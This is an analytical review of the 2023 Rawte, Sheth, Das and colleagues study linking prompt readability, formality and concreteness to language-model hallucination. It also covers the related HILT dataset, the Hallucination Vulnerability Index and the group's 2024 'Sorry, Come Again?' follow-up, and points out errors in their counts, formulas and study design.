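# Prompt wording and hallucination in language models: the 2023 study by Rawte, Sheth, Das and colleagues

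## The hallucination categories, dataset and index behind the study

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It starts from text supplied by a user, called the prompt, and builds a passage one piece at a time. This process does not check the text against facts, so a fluent passage may contain false dates or quote people who do not exist. Researchers call it hallucination when a model's output states something false or made up as if it were fact. The term remains in common use, though some people dislike it, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who prefers "confabulation".

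In *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (September 2023), Rawte, Priya and four colleagues examined whether the wording of a prompt is related to how often language models hallucinate. They scored prompts for readability, formality and concreteness (the degree to which words name things one can see or touch). They reported fewer hallucinations after formal and concrete prompts, and a mixed result for readability.

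Vipula Rawte, the first author, completed a doctorate under Amit Sheth at the Artificial Intelligence Institute of the University of South Carolina. Sheth, a professor of computer science, was the institute's founding director from July 2019 to September 2023, according to its profile page *Dr. Amit Sheth*. Amitava Das, the last author, was at the same institute. The other three authors worked at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur and the Islamic University of Technology in Bangladesh. None of the group's papers lists who did which part, so the findings belong to the group rather than to Sheth in particular.

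The prompt study is short and preliminary, and it uses data that the group described at much greater length a month later in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In that paper, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) classified hallucinations, hired people to label them, and proposed the Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI), a score for ranking models. Four of the eight authors, including Sheth, also co-wrote the prompt study. The HVI paper appeared in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

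### How the group sorts hallucinations

The HVI paper's broadest distinction is whether the prompt is factually correct. A hallucination in response to a correct prompt is a "factual mirage". When the prompt is false and the model makes up a story based on it, the result is a "silver lining". Both categories have intrinsic and extrinsic forms.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" already had a usual meaning in this field, which the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) takes as its starting point. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material that the model had to work from. An extrinsic one adds something that this material cannot confirm. Rawte and colleagues keep the words, but their examples follow a different line, closer to how far the model strays and how persuasively:

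- Intrinsic factual mirage: for the prompt "Capital of France", the model adds that Paris is also the world's fashion capital.
- Extrinsic factual mirage: for a prompt about building the Eiffel Tower, the model has the tower commemorating the centenary of a "European Civil War". It marked the centenary of the French Revolution.
- Intrinsic silver lining: a false prompt announces that cell phone numbers are about to go public, and the model attributes this to a "Right to Information" policy.
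- Extrinsic silver lining: a false prompt announces that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk are getting married, and the model describes the ceremony, down to the number of guests and a saxophone solo.

On the older definition, the remark about Paris would not be intrinsic, because it contradicts nothing in its prompt, and the phone-number policy would be extrinsic, because nobody could check it against the prompt. The difference matters because Rawte and colleagues return to the older definition when they explain why extrinsic hallucination is riskier, saying that the prompt offers no way to verify it. That reason does not distinguish between their own examples of the two kinds. *HalluLens* also treats hallucination and factual error as separate problems, whereas the HVI paper defines hallucination as departure from the real facts.

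Annotators also grade the severity of each hallucination as mild (superficial in its effect), moderate (fictitious or tangential facts) or alarming (material radically unlike the topic of the prompt). Each hallucination belongs to one of six categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example in the HVI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Generated golem | An invented person | A rescuer named Hasan Cetin speaks after the earthquake in Turkey; there is no evidence that he exists |
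| Geographic erratum | A wrong place | The British prime minister visits the Pentagon during a trip to India |
| Numeric nuisance | A wrong number | Twitter cuts "8% or roughly 600 people"; the true figures were 200 people and about 10% |
| Virtual voice | An invented quotation | Pfizer's chief executive calls the company's COVID-19 vaccine "a giant leap for humanity" |
| Acronym ambiguity | A wrong expansion of an acronym | RLHF, a training method, becomes "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback"; the R stands for "reinforcement" |
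| Time wrap | A mixture of periods | President Barack Obama rules out sending troops to the war in Ukraine, during Joe Biden's presidency |

These categories overlap. Hasan Cetin is an invented person, but the passage also quotes him at length, so the sentence could just as well count as a virtual voice. A few of the appendix examples have odder labels. One passage refers to Mexico's "National Electoral Institute (INE)", which the group lists as an acronym hallucination because INE stands for *Instituto Nacional Electoral*, although the model's English translation was correct. In another, the false prompt claims that Hillary Clinton wants to abolish the Second Amendment. The model rejects the claim but garbles the name of the National Rifle Association. The group still labels this example silver lining, which it defines as building a captivating story on a false prompt, so the number of silver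 lining cases doesn't measure how often models accepted a false prompt.

### The HILT dataset

Rawte and colleagues applied this scheme to a dataset they named HILT, for "HallucInation eLiciTation". They used tweets from the New York Times as factually correct prompts and headlines from Politifact, an American fact-checking site, as false ones. Fifteen models each wrote 5,000 passages, half in response to each source, for a total of 75,000. The models varied widely and included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-2 and XLNet. XLNet has 340 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

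Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the passages sentence by sentence. The researchers first labelled 2,000 samples themselves and hired only workers who matched those labels more than 90% of the time. Four workers judged each sentence, and a statistical tool called MACE combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. The labelling screen showed the prompt, the full passage, the sentence in question and buttons for the categories. The description of the screen mentions no reference article, which matters more for some categories than for others, because it is harder to establish that a named rescuer does not exist than to look up what RLHF stands for.

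Workers could choose only one category per sentence. The group acknowledges that this is a simplification, and gives as an example a sentence about the Eiffel Tower that gets both the historical event and the construction date wrong. Counts for individual categories are therefore probably too low where sentences contain more than one kind of error.

Rawte and colleagues report agreement between labellers using Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. For the New York Times half of the dataset, kappa was 0.79 for the choice between intrinsic, extrinsic and no hallucination, 0.78 for the category and 0.75 for the degree. For the Politifact half, the figures were 0.76, 0.88 and 0.62. These are good scores by the usual conventions, but they come from three graduate students who labelled 10% of the items. The paper gives no such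 figure for the crowd workers whose labels make up the dataset. The scores therefore support the claim that careful people can apply the scheme consistently, but they don't establish that the labels on the 75,000 passages are reliable. An outside survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), also warns that human scoring in the group's benchmark may introduce annotation bias.

There is also a problem with the totals. The preprint of the HVI paper gives the number of hallucinated sentences as 129,000, and its table of statistics breaks this down by category:

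| Kind of hallucination | Sum of the six categories | Total as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic factual mirage | 30,225 | 30,225 |
| Extrinsic factual mirage | 40,825 | 40,825 |
| Intrinsic silver lining | 16,584 | 33,168 |
| Extrinsic silver lining | 25,418 | 25,418 |
| All four | 113,052 | 129,636 |

The printed total for intrinsic silver lining is exactly twice the sum of its column, most likely because someone included the column's total when adding it up. If so, HILT has about 113,000 hallucinated sentences. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) still gives the larger figure of 129,000, out of 492,000 sentences. The corrected sum lowers the hallucinated share from about 26% to 23%.

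The slip does not affect the factual mirage half, which is the half that matters for the prompt study. The study's counts for invented people, places, numbers and acronyms are identical to HILT's. Invented or unsupported quotations are by far the largest category in HILT as a whole, with 42,544 sentences, and wrong acronyms are the smallest, with 4,310. The news prompts may partly explain the number of quotations, because news stories are full of them and a model that imitates those stories has to make some up.

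### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

The index is supposed to turn these labels into one number per model, from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for models more prone to hallucinate. Rawte and colleagues hoped that policymakers would use it to compare models. They print the formula as follows:

$$\mathrm{HVI}_x = \frac{100}{2U}\left[\sum_{x=1}^{U}\big(N(x)-N(\mathrm{EFM})\big)\big(1-P(\mathrm{EFM})+\delta_1\big)+\big(N(x)-N(\mathrm{ESL})\big)\big(1-P(\mathrm{ESL})+\delta_2\big)\right]$$

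$U$ is the total number of sentences, and $N(x)$ is the number of hallucinated sentences that model $x$ produced. $N(\mathrm{EFM})$ and $N(\mathrm{ESL})$ are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings. The two $\delta$ terms are corrections that depend on the model's rank among the others, and the group initially sets them to zero.

The paper leaves two parts of the index's formula unclear. It does not define $P$, but the natural guess is that $P(\mathrm{EFM})$ is the share of all sentences that are extrinsic factual mirages, and likewise for $P(\mathrm{ESL})$. It also uses $x$ for a model on the left of the equation and for sentences in the sum on the right. Nothing inside the bracket changes from sentence to sentence, so the sum would just multiply the result by $U$ and push it far above 100. The group presumably meant the bracket to be evaluated once, which keeps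 the index between 0 and 100.

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, 40 of them hallucinated, and both $\delta$ terms are zero. If 10 of the 40 are extrinsic factual mirages and 10 are extrinsic silver linings, each half of the bracket is (40 − 10) × (1 − 0.10) = 27, the two halves sum to 54, and the index is 54 × 100/200 = 27. If there are 20 of each, every hallucination is extrinsic, each half is (40 − 20) × (1 − 0.20) = 16, and the index is 16. With no extrinsic cases, the index would be 40.

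So for a fixed number of hallucinations, the index falls as more of them are of the kind the group considers riskier. This doesn't depend on the guess about $P$. If $P$ is a share of the hallucinated sentences instead of all sentences, the values still fall, from 40 with no extrinsic cases to 22.5 with 10 of each and 10 with 20 of each. The index falls because subtracting the extrinsic cases from the total leaves mostly intrinsic ones, which Rawte and colleagues describe as minor and say they left out of the calculation.

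The index does not always fall when a model hallucinates more. A model with 20 intrinsic hallucinations and no others scores 20, and adding 10 extrinsic cases of each kind raises its score to 27. But adding 20 more intrinsic cases instead would raise it to 40, so the index still ranks the two types in the wrong order.

It is unclear whether the $\delta$ terms repair this, because the printed description is not enough to work out the final ranking. The paper computes them as the mean of the first-pass scores plus or minus the model's rank times the standard deviation, then rescales the results. It does not say when to add and when to subtract. If the first-pass scores are in the tens and the corrections enter the formula unscaled, they would be much larger than the $1-P$ terms, which never exceed 1. The formula may contain a misprint that was not in the group's own code. The automated version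 in *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2024) adds up weighted category counts and subtracts nothing.

The text of the HVI paper conflicts with its published scores. According to the text, virtual voice "significantly increases from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4", but in the appendix table of scores by category, GPT-3.5 has 8 for virtual voice in both halves of the dataset and GPT-4 has 0. The text also describes geographic errors as rare in small models such as T5, but T5 scores 55 for them after true prompts. Rankings of models by this index therefore deserve little weight, and the labelled sentences are the more useful part of the work.

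### Less concrete words in the output

The HVI paper also proposes reducing hallucination by replacing high-entropy words in a passage after the model has written it, which seems at first sight to contradict the prompt study. High-entropy words occur at points where a model spreads its probability over many candidates, with no clear favourite. The group cites earlier evidence that hallucination is more likely where a model is uncertain. Since the public cannot inspect the internals of a commercial model like GPT-3, one smaller open model finds these words and another replaces them. For GPT-3's text, the best of 16 model pairings lowered hallucination by 10.66, in units that the paper does not state. Six annotators judged a sample of 2,000 items to see whether the hallucinations had gone.

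In this setting, Rawte and colleagues suggest that the replacements should be less concrete than the originals. In their worked example, a report of an earthquake that killed "at least 109 people" in Izmir and Mugla becomes one that killed "at least number people" in "unknown and unknown", and Hasan Cetin becomes "local rescuer person". The edited text contains fewer false claims because it contains less information overall. The results also don't isolate the effect of concreteness, because they compare pairs of models rather than vaguer and more specific replacements.

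The advice is about a model's answers rather than the prompts that the study examines, so a person could follow both by asking a specific question and preferring a vague answer wherever the model is unsure.

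## The September 2023 study: method, findings and limits

Rawte and colleagues already had tens of thousands of labelled sentences when they wrote the prompt study. They added three scores for the prompts to check whether hallucination varies with their wording.

### The three scores

All three scores are older than modern language models. Readability is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

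$$R = 206.835 - 1.015\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}\right) - 84.6\left(\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

Higher scores mean easier text, so short sentences made of short words do best. The formula takes no account of what the words mean.

The formality score comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*:

$$F = \frac{\text{noun} + \text{adjective} + \text{preposition} + \text{article} - \text{pronoun} - \text{verb} - \text{adverb} - \text{interjection} + 100}{2}$$

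Each term is the percentage of words in the text that belong to that class, which keeps the score between 0 and 100. The idea is that words like "he" and "here" make sense only to someone who knows the situation, whereas nouns and the words that accompany them depend less on context. Heylighen and Dewaele call avoiding ambiguity in this way "deep" formality, and distinguish it from "surface" formality, which concerns style.

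Rawte and colleagues describe formality as "sophistication, decorum, or politeness", which sounds more like surface formality, but their formula measures deep formality. Changing "Who owned the ships?" to "Who possessed the vessels?" makes the question stiffer but doesn't change its score, because each new word is the same part of speech as the one it replaces. So even if the formality result is right, it is not evidence that models respond better to politeness.

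Concreteness is an average. In 2014 Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published human ratings for 37,058 English words and 2,896 two-word expressions, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). For a prompt of $n$ words with ratings $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The prompt study does not report how it treats words that have no rating. This could matter a good deal for news, which is full of names and figures. The concreteness score also differs from specificity, since a word like "dog" is very concrete but does not identify a particular dog. The study's research questions nonetheless treat the two as nearly the same.

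The group then sorted the prompts into three bands on each score:

| Band | Readability and formality | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 or less | up to 2.5 |
| Mid | 31 to 70 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| High | 71 or more | 3.5 and above |

The paper gives no reason for these boundaries, and it uses the same ones for readability and formality even though the two scales are unrelated. The low formality band is hard to reach. A text scores 30 only if its pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections outnumber the other four classes by 40% of all its words, which almost never happens in news writing.

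### The Boston Tea Party example

The study opens with a prompt about the Boston Tea Party, the 1773 protest in which American colonists dumped tea from three ships into Boston Harbor. Asked "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", a model answered that the ships were British-owned, which Rawte and colleagues mark as a hallucination. They then reworded the prompt as "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?", and the model named a partnership of American merchants led by Francis Rotch. They credit the improvement to added context that made the prompt "more formal and concrete".

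Rawte and colleagues do not print scores for the two prompts, but two of the three, readability and formality, are easy to work out by hand. The original prompt has 9 words and 11 syllables, so its readability is 206.835 − 1.015 × 9 − 84.6 × 11/9, or about 94. Seven of its words raise the formality score (four nouns, two articles and a preposition) and two lower it ("who" and "owned"), so its formality is (77.8 − 22.2 + 100)/2, or about 78. The rewritten prompt has 12 words and 19 syllables, and its formality depends slightly on whether "which" counts as a pronoun.

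| Prompt | Readability | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 (high band) | 78 (high band) |
| Rewrite | 61 (mid band) | 83 or 88 (high band) |

So the rewrite does not move the prompt into a different formality band. The score that changes band is readability, which gets worse.

The group's software may have computed formality differently. *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2024) gives a formality of 51.5 for a 13-word question about the same ships, which is the result of putting raw word counts into the formula. Percentages would give 61.5. On raw counts, the two prompts here would score 52.5 and about 54, again in the same band. But to reach the high band, a prompt would need 42 more words from the first four classes than from the last four, and few tweets are long enough for that. It therefore seems unlikely that the group sorted its prompts this way.

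The bigger problem is that the rewritten prompt contains part of the answer. The model had wrongly described the ships as British-owned, and the new prompt includes the fact that the owner was an American merchant. It also names the ship and covers one ship instead of three. Only someone who already knew that the Dartmouth had an American owner could have written it. The example shows that a model can do better with more information, but it provides little evidence about the effects of formality or concreteness.

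### Data and design

Unlike this example, the prompts in the main analysis are 2,500 news tweets from the New York Times. The group gave each one to fifteen models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which produced 37,500 passages. The group describes annotating "2,500 text snippets", but this must be the number of prompts, since 2,500 passages would have to contain more than 14 hallucinated sentences each on average.

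The labels cover invented people, wrong places, wrong numbers and wrongly expanded acronyms. The table compares their counts with those for the factual mirage half of HILT, the half with true prompts:

| Category | Prompt study | HILT, intrinsic + extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 14,850 | 5,550 + 9,300 |
| Location | 13,050 | 6,225 + 6,825 |
| Number | 7,275 | 2,025 + 5,250 |
| Acronym | 1,225 | 675 + 550 |
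| Sum | 36,400 | 36,400 |

The study gives the total as 36,910, which is 510 too many. All four counts match those in HILT, so the study almost certainly uses the same labels to investigate a new question. It extends the work on HILT, and any weaknesses in the labelling carry over. It never computes an HVI, so the problems with that formula do not affect it.

The study leaves out the other two HILT categories, invented quotations (28,050 sentences) and mixed-up periods (6,600), which together make up 49% of the hallucinated sentences that followed true prompts. Rawte and colleagues do not explain the omission. The finding of "fewer hallucinations" therefore covers only about half of the hallucinations, and formal prompts could in principle lead to more invented quotations without this appearing in the results. Because workers could choose only one label per sentence, leaving out quotations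 probably also removes some invented people. For example, a sentence quoting a rescuer who does not exist would be counted if it was labelled as an invented person but left out if it was labelled as an invented quotation.

Another problem with the acronym category is the study's example, the prompt "Robert used PDF for his math homework". A model explained that PDF "most likely" means Portable Document Format, which the group calls a hallucination because PDF stands for probability density function in mathematics. But people hand in homework as PDF files, so the model's reading is at least as natural as the group's.

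### Findings

The study presents its results in three charts, one for each score, with a few sentences on each. The sentences give the direction of each result but no numbers.

More formal prompts typically led to fewer hallucinations, and the group singles out names and locations as the categories where they helped. More concrete prompts, meaning clearer and more specific ones, also tended to go with fewer hallucinations, especially for numbers and acronyms. The group adds that both effects are more visible in advanced models "like GPT-4, OPT, and their later iterations". The study's list of models includes no later version of either, so no data support that part of the claim.

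Prompts that were easier to read tended to produce fewer hallucinations, but so did some difficult prompts that were more formal. Rawte and colleagues conclude that the readability results are "somewhat uncertain". They also asked whether prompt length matters and whether different models react differently to readability, but they answer neither question in their written findings.

The group fairly calls the work a "preliminary exploratory investigation". The results are a reasonable basis for designing an experiment, but a much weaker one for advice on how to write prompts.

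### Counts, comparisons and chance

Neither the text nor the tables give the number of prompts in each band. This is a serious gap, because the group describes easier prompts as having "fewer instances" of hallucination without specifying whether it is comparing counts or rates. If 2,000 prompts fell in the mid band and 100 in the high band, and every prompt led to exactly one hallucinated sentence, the mid band would have 2,000 hallucinations and the high band 100, even though wording made no difference. Expressing each band as a percentage of all hallucinations would not help. The group would need to divide each band's count by its number of prompts or, better, by the number of sentences the models wrote. The spread of scores the group published in 2024 suggests that some of the outer bands were nearly empty.

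The study also includes no statistical test. Three scores, four categories and fifteen models allow 180 separate comparisons between bands, and some would show large differences by chance. This risk is greatest for acronyms. Divided evenly, the 1,225 acronym errors come to about 27 per model in each band, and a nearly empty band would have far fewer. Because all fifteen models received the same tweets, the sample for a question about prompt wording is closer to 2,500 tweets than to 37,500 passages.

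### Topic, length and overlapping scores

The study compares different tweets rather than different wordings of the same tweet, so any difference between the bands could come from what the tweets are about.

Two of the tweets printed in the HVI paper show how this might happen. One reports that more than 100,000 people protested in Mexico against laws "hobbling the nation's election agency", and calls the agency a pillar of democracy. It is a single 40-word sentence with a readability score of roughly 14 to 22, depending on how one counts the syllables in "100,000". The other is about the true story behind the film *Cocaine Bear*, and scores around 54 to 63. The first is harder to read and has more abstract words, but it is also about a government institution, and institutions often have acronyms. The model's passage on Mexico mentions the "INE", which the group labelled as a hallucination.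 A story about a bear offers fewer chances for this kind of error. If tweets about politics are generally more abstract, concrete prompts would go with fewer acronym errors even if concreteness itself had no effect.

A similar explanation may apply to the result for names and places. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, including names, so a tweet that scores high may simply name more of the people and places involved, leaving the model fewer to make up. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern, and it would mean that the information in the prompt helps rather than its style. The Boston Tea Party example also suggests this.

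Length is another possible cause. A longer tweet can supply more facts, and longer sentences lower the readability score. The length of the model's answer matters too, because each extra sentence is another chance for a mistake, but the study does not report how long the answers were.

Finally, the three scores overlap, so looking at them one at a time cannot show which one matters. The readability result suggests this overlap, since the difficult prompts that did well were the more formal ones. In 2024 the group listed this as a limitation, writing that the three properties "are NOT independent". The same overlap appears in research on formality. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) describes a revised formality score that includes the concreteness of words and the simplicity of sentences, and that separates genres better than the original.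 For the prompt study, a regression could have estimated the effect of each score with the other two, and the length of the prompt, held constant.

### Whether formality scores work for single tweets

The formality score was not meant for texts this short. In their 2002 paper *Variation in the contextuality of language*, Heylighen and Dewaele warned that a sample would probably need a few hundred words for the measure to be even minimally reliable. They wrote that one should compute it for single sentences only "for purposes of illustration". The documentation of *formality*, a software package that calculates the score, repeats this warning.

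An example from the prompt study shows why. It contrasts a formal sentence, "Those recommendations were unsolicited and undesirable", with an informal one, "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER". The informal sentence scores 50. The formal one scores 58 if "those" counts as a pronoun and 67 if it does not, so both sentences fall in the mid band. If the total also excludes words outside the eight classes, as in the software documentation's formula, the formal sentence scores 75, which is in the high band. In a text of several hundred words, these decisions would hardly matter.

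Other evidence is more favorable to the score. Lahiri and Lu (2011), in *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality*, also call the measure less reliable for texts shorter than a whole document. But they report that in earlier work by Lahiri and colleagues, the scores of single sentences broadly followed the expected order of genres and correlated well with human judgments. So the score does carry some information about the formality of single sentences, at least when they come from sources as different as academic papers and internet forums.

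The tweets in the prompt study all come from one newspaper, which makes them harder to rank by formality than text from different genres. Even people find it difficult to rank sentences within a genre. Lahiri and Lu had two students rate 500 sentences for formality on a five-point scale. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.62 for all the sentences together, 0.42 for news sentences alone and 0.16 for sentences from academic papers. Many tweets in the prompt study are therefore probably in the wrong formality band. This is not a reason to think the formality finding is false, because a noisy score would usually make a real relationship look weaker.

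### News that the models had not read

Several of the tweets printed in the HVI paper are about events in February 2023, including the aftermath of the earthquake in Turkey and the release of *Cocaine Bear*. At least eight of the fifteen models came out before 2023. GPT-2 and XLNet date from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020, so the tweet was their only source of information about these events.

In one printed answer, a model given the tweet about rescue workers in Turkey described a 7.0 magnitude earthquake in the Aegean Sea that hit Izmir. Those details fit a different earthquake, in October 2020. In another, a model given a tweet about Ward Stone, a retired wildlife pathologist, wrote that he had died in 2019 at 94, but he died in 2023 at 84.

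Rewording the tweet could not have supplied the missing facts unless the new wording contained them. Errors caused by missing facts would appear in every band and could hide a real effect of wording. They could also exaggerate one if formal tweets contain more facts for the model to repeat. The group could have separated these errors from the effect of wording by splitting the tweets by whether each model's training data ended before or after the event, but the group does not report doing so.

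## The group's 2024 follow-up: new score ranges and rewritten prompts

In March 2024 the group returned to prompt wording with more models and a method for rewriting prompts, called SCA ("Sorry, Come Again?"). Rawte and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because they miss parts of the prompt, so wording the same prompt more clearly should reduce hallucinations.

The paper first repeats the 2023 comparison between tweets, with new data and new score ranges. It then compares prompts with their rewritten versions. This is a better design because both versions have the same subject and differ mainly in wording.

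### New data and different error counts

Twenty-one models each wrote 2,500 passages in response to New York Times tweets, 52,500 in all. They include all fifteen models from 2023 except GPT-3, plus seven new ones, among them Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon. The labels again cover four kinds of error, with mixed-up times replacing acronym errors. They still omit invented quotations, the largest category in HILT.

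| Category | Earlier labels (37,500 passages) | 2024 labels (52,500 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 14,850 | 9,570 |
| Location | 13,050 | 32,190 |
| Number | 7,275 | 11,745 |
| Time | 6,600 (HILT only) | 36,105 |
| Sum | 41,775 | 89,610 |

Errors per passage fell by half for people and roughly quadrupled for times. The addition of new models is unlikely to explain this. If the older models still made about 6,600 time errors, the seven new ones would have had to make the other 29,500 in 17,500 passages, nearly ten times the earlier rate. Longer passages would not explain it either, since they should have increased errors about people too.

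A more likely explanation is that workers applied the labels differently. In HILT they could choose only one category per sentence, and Rawte and colleagues say they followed similar guidelines in 2024, so a sentence with an invented person and a wrong date could have moved from one category to the other. Rawte and colleagues don't discuss the change or report how well the new labellers agreed, so the 2024 findings about particular categories are hard to compare with those from 2023.

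### How uneven the 2023 bands were

The SCA paper gives the standard deviation of each score, a measure of how widely the prompts are spread, which the 2023 study did not. It also uses new bands:

| Score | Low | Mid | High | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | up to 13.68 | 13.69 to 52.42 | above 52.42 | 19.37 |
| Formality | up to 45.65 | 45.66 to 70 | above 70 | 12.1 |
| Concreteness | up to 3.03 | 3.03 to 3.47 | above 3.47 | 0.22 |

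Each middle band is about two standard deviations wide, so the group almost certainly set the boundaries one standard deviation on either side of the mean. The means would then be about 33 for readability, 58 for formality and 3.25 for concreteness.

These figures make it possible to estimate how many prompts fell into each of the 2023 bands. The estimates below assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve and that the 2023 tweets were similar, which is likely, because Rawte and colleagues also used 2,500 tweets from the same newspaper.

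| Score | 2023 low band | 2023 mid band | 2023 high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 1,090 | 1,340 | 70 |
| Formality | 27 | 2,080 | 390 |
| Concreteness | 1 | 2,180 | 320 |

The low concreteness band is the most extreme case, because its upper limit of 2.5 is more than three standard deviations below the mean. The bell curve is only an approximation, but any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, however lopsided, would have at most about 8% of the prompts in that band.

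These numbers also help show whether the 2023 charts compared counts or rates. If wording made no difference and the group counted hallucinations, the mid readability band would have the most, difficult prompts somewhat fewer and easy prompts hardly any. That is close to the mixed pattern the group reported. But counts would also be lowest for informal and abstract prompts, because there were so few of them, and the group reported the opposite. The charts for formality and concreteness therefore more likely show rates. If so, the rate for informal prompts comes from about 27 tweets and the rate for abstract prompts from perhaps one, which is too few to support a conclusion. The only useful comparison for those two scores is between the mid and high bands.

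The new boundaries fix this problem, since each outer band should contain about 400 prompts. They also change what the labels mean. A readability score of 60 moved from the mid band in 2023 to the high band in 2024. Almost every prompt in the new low concreteness band would have been in the old mid band.

Only 0.44 now separates the top of the low concreteness band from the bottom of the high one. In a 20-word tweet, replacing about three abstract words with concrete ones would be enough to cross that gap.

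### The changed finding on concreteness

In 2023 Rawte and colleagues reported fewer hallucinations with more concrete prompts. In 2024 they reported that prompts with concreteness scores between 2.2 and 3.3 work best, and that models do not process prompts that score above 3.3 well.

Since the average prompt scores 3.25, about 60% of prompts should fall in the recommended range. Almost none should fall below 2.2, so hardly any data support the lower limit. The follow-up effectively found that prompts of average or below-average concreteness did better than more concrete ones, nearly the reverse of the 2023 result.

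The paper does not present it as a reversal. The same list of findings recommends raising a prompt's concreteness to prevent errors about people and places, and the abstract describes low concreteness as an obstacle to comprehension. These statements would be consistent if the best results came just below 3.3, but then the recommended range should not extend down to 2.2. The chart used to support the finding sorts prompts into three bands, and 3.3 lies inside the middle one, so the group must have found that boundary some other way. The chart's caption also doesn't specify what its "percentage of hallucination" is a percentage of.

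The categories that benefit also changed. In 2023, concreteness helped with numbers and acronyms, while formality helped with names and places. In 2024, concreteness helped with people and places. Dropping the acronym category cannot explain this, because both studies include numbers. The group acknowledges that the scores overlap, which may be one reason for the change. If formal tweets also tend to be concrete, a small change in the data or score ranges could shift the apparent benefit from one score to the other. The group still chose concreteness as "the actionable feature" and described readability as the weakest of the three signals.

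### Formality scores from raw word counts

The 51.5 for the Boston ships question is not the only formality score in the SCA paper that appears to come from raw word counts instead of percentages. The paper's example of an informal sentence is "The big thing in the corner dates from the 18th century". Ten of its eleven words raise the score, counting "18th" as an adjective, and one lowers it. The two versions of the calculation give:

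$$F_{\text{percentages}} = \frac{90.9 - 9.1 + 100}{2} = 90.9 \qquad F_{\text{raw counts}} = \frac{10 - 1 + 100}{2} = 54.5$$

The paper gives the informal sentence a score of 54.5. It gives 62 to its formal example, a 24-word description of a wooden cupboard with gold inlays. Calculating the formal score by hand gives 57.5 to 59 with raw counts, depending on how "next" and "2" are classified, and 81 to 88 with percentages, so the printed score matches neither method. The correct formula uses percentages, and it ranks the two examples in the wrong order because the informal sentence's percentage score is higher. Raw counts rank them correctly only because the formal sentence is longer and has more nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in total.

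As in 2023, this mistake probably did not affect the bands, because with raw counts a standard deviation of 12 would require the balance between the two groups of word classes to vary by about 24 words from tweet to tweet. Readers therefore can't use the bands to interpret the example scores.

### How SCA rewrites a prompt

The rewriting method has five steps:

1. GPT-3 writes up to five paraphrases of the prompt. Software discards those that differ from the original by two words or fewer, and those that another model judges not to follow from it.
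2. For each version, the software estimates how much each word affects the model's output. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word. The group averages the results of three variants because it did not know which was best.
3. The software averages these word scores across all the versions and measures how close each version is to the average.
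4. A topic model, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, provides another measure of similarity.
5. The version with the highest mean of the two similarity scores becomes the new prompt. It can be the original.

These steps favour the most typical version. A word missing from a version counts as zero, so a paraphrase does well if it shares its important words with the others. None of the steps uses readability, formality or concreteness. Typical wording may often be clear, but the procedure doesn't check this.

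It is hard to tell what the topic model adds. Topic models usually work on large collections of documents, but this one gets six short texts. In the paper's worked example, the two similarity scores match for every version shown, so averaging them has no effect.

Integrated gradients also need access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Both are among the 21 models whose average results the paper reports, but it does not explain how the group included them. Its charts of word importance before and after adding pauses cover eleven models, all open.

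The pauses are the other part of SCA. A pause token is a symbol with no meaning of its own that gives the model extra steps of computation before it continues. Earlier work by Goyal and colleagues had found that such tokens can improve reasoning. Rawte and colleagues insert them after conjunctions, and choose how many according to the text before each pause:

$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\delta_1 F + \delta_2 C}{l_w}$$

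Here $F$ is formality, $C$ is concreteness, $l_w$ is the length in words, and the $\delta$ terms are weights whose values the paper does not give. The paper prints $\delta_1$ twice, presumably by mistake. A high score leads to two pause tokens, a medium score to five, and a low score to ten. The score's name is misleading, because the score rises as the text becomes more concrete.

The score may also depend mostly on length. If both weights are 1, text with average formality and concreteness scores 6.1 when it is 10 words long and 2.0 when it is 30 words long. Raising or lowering formality by one standard deviation changes either score by only about a fifth. So longer passages would get more pauses almost regardless of their style.

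### Results of rewriting and pausing

To measure hallucination, the group searched Google for the prompt, picked the 20 sentences most similar to it from the results, and used a textual entailment model to compare them with the passage. Such a model estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The support scores, averaged over the 21 models, were as follows:

| Category | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Paraphrase, pauses and LoRA | Paraphrase, pauses and reverse proxy tuning |
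|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Time | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

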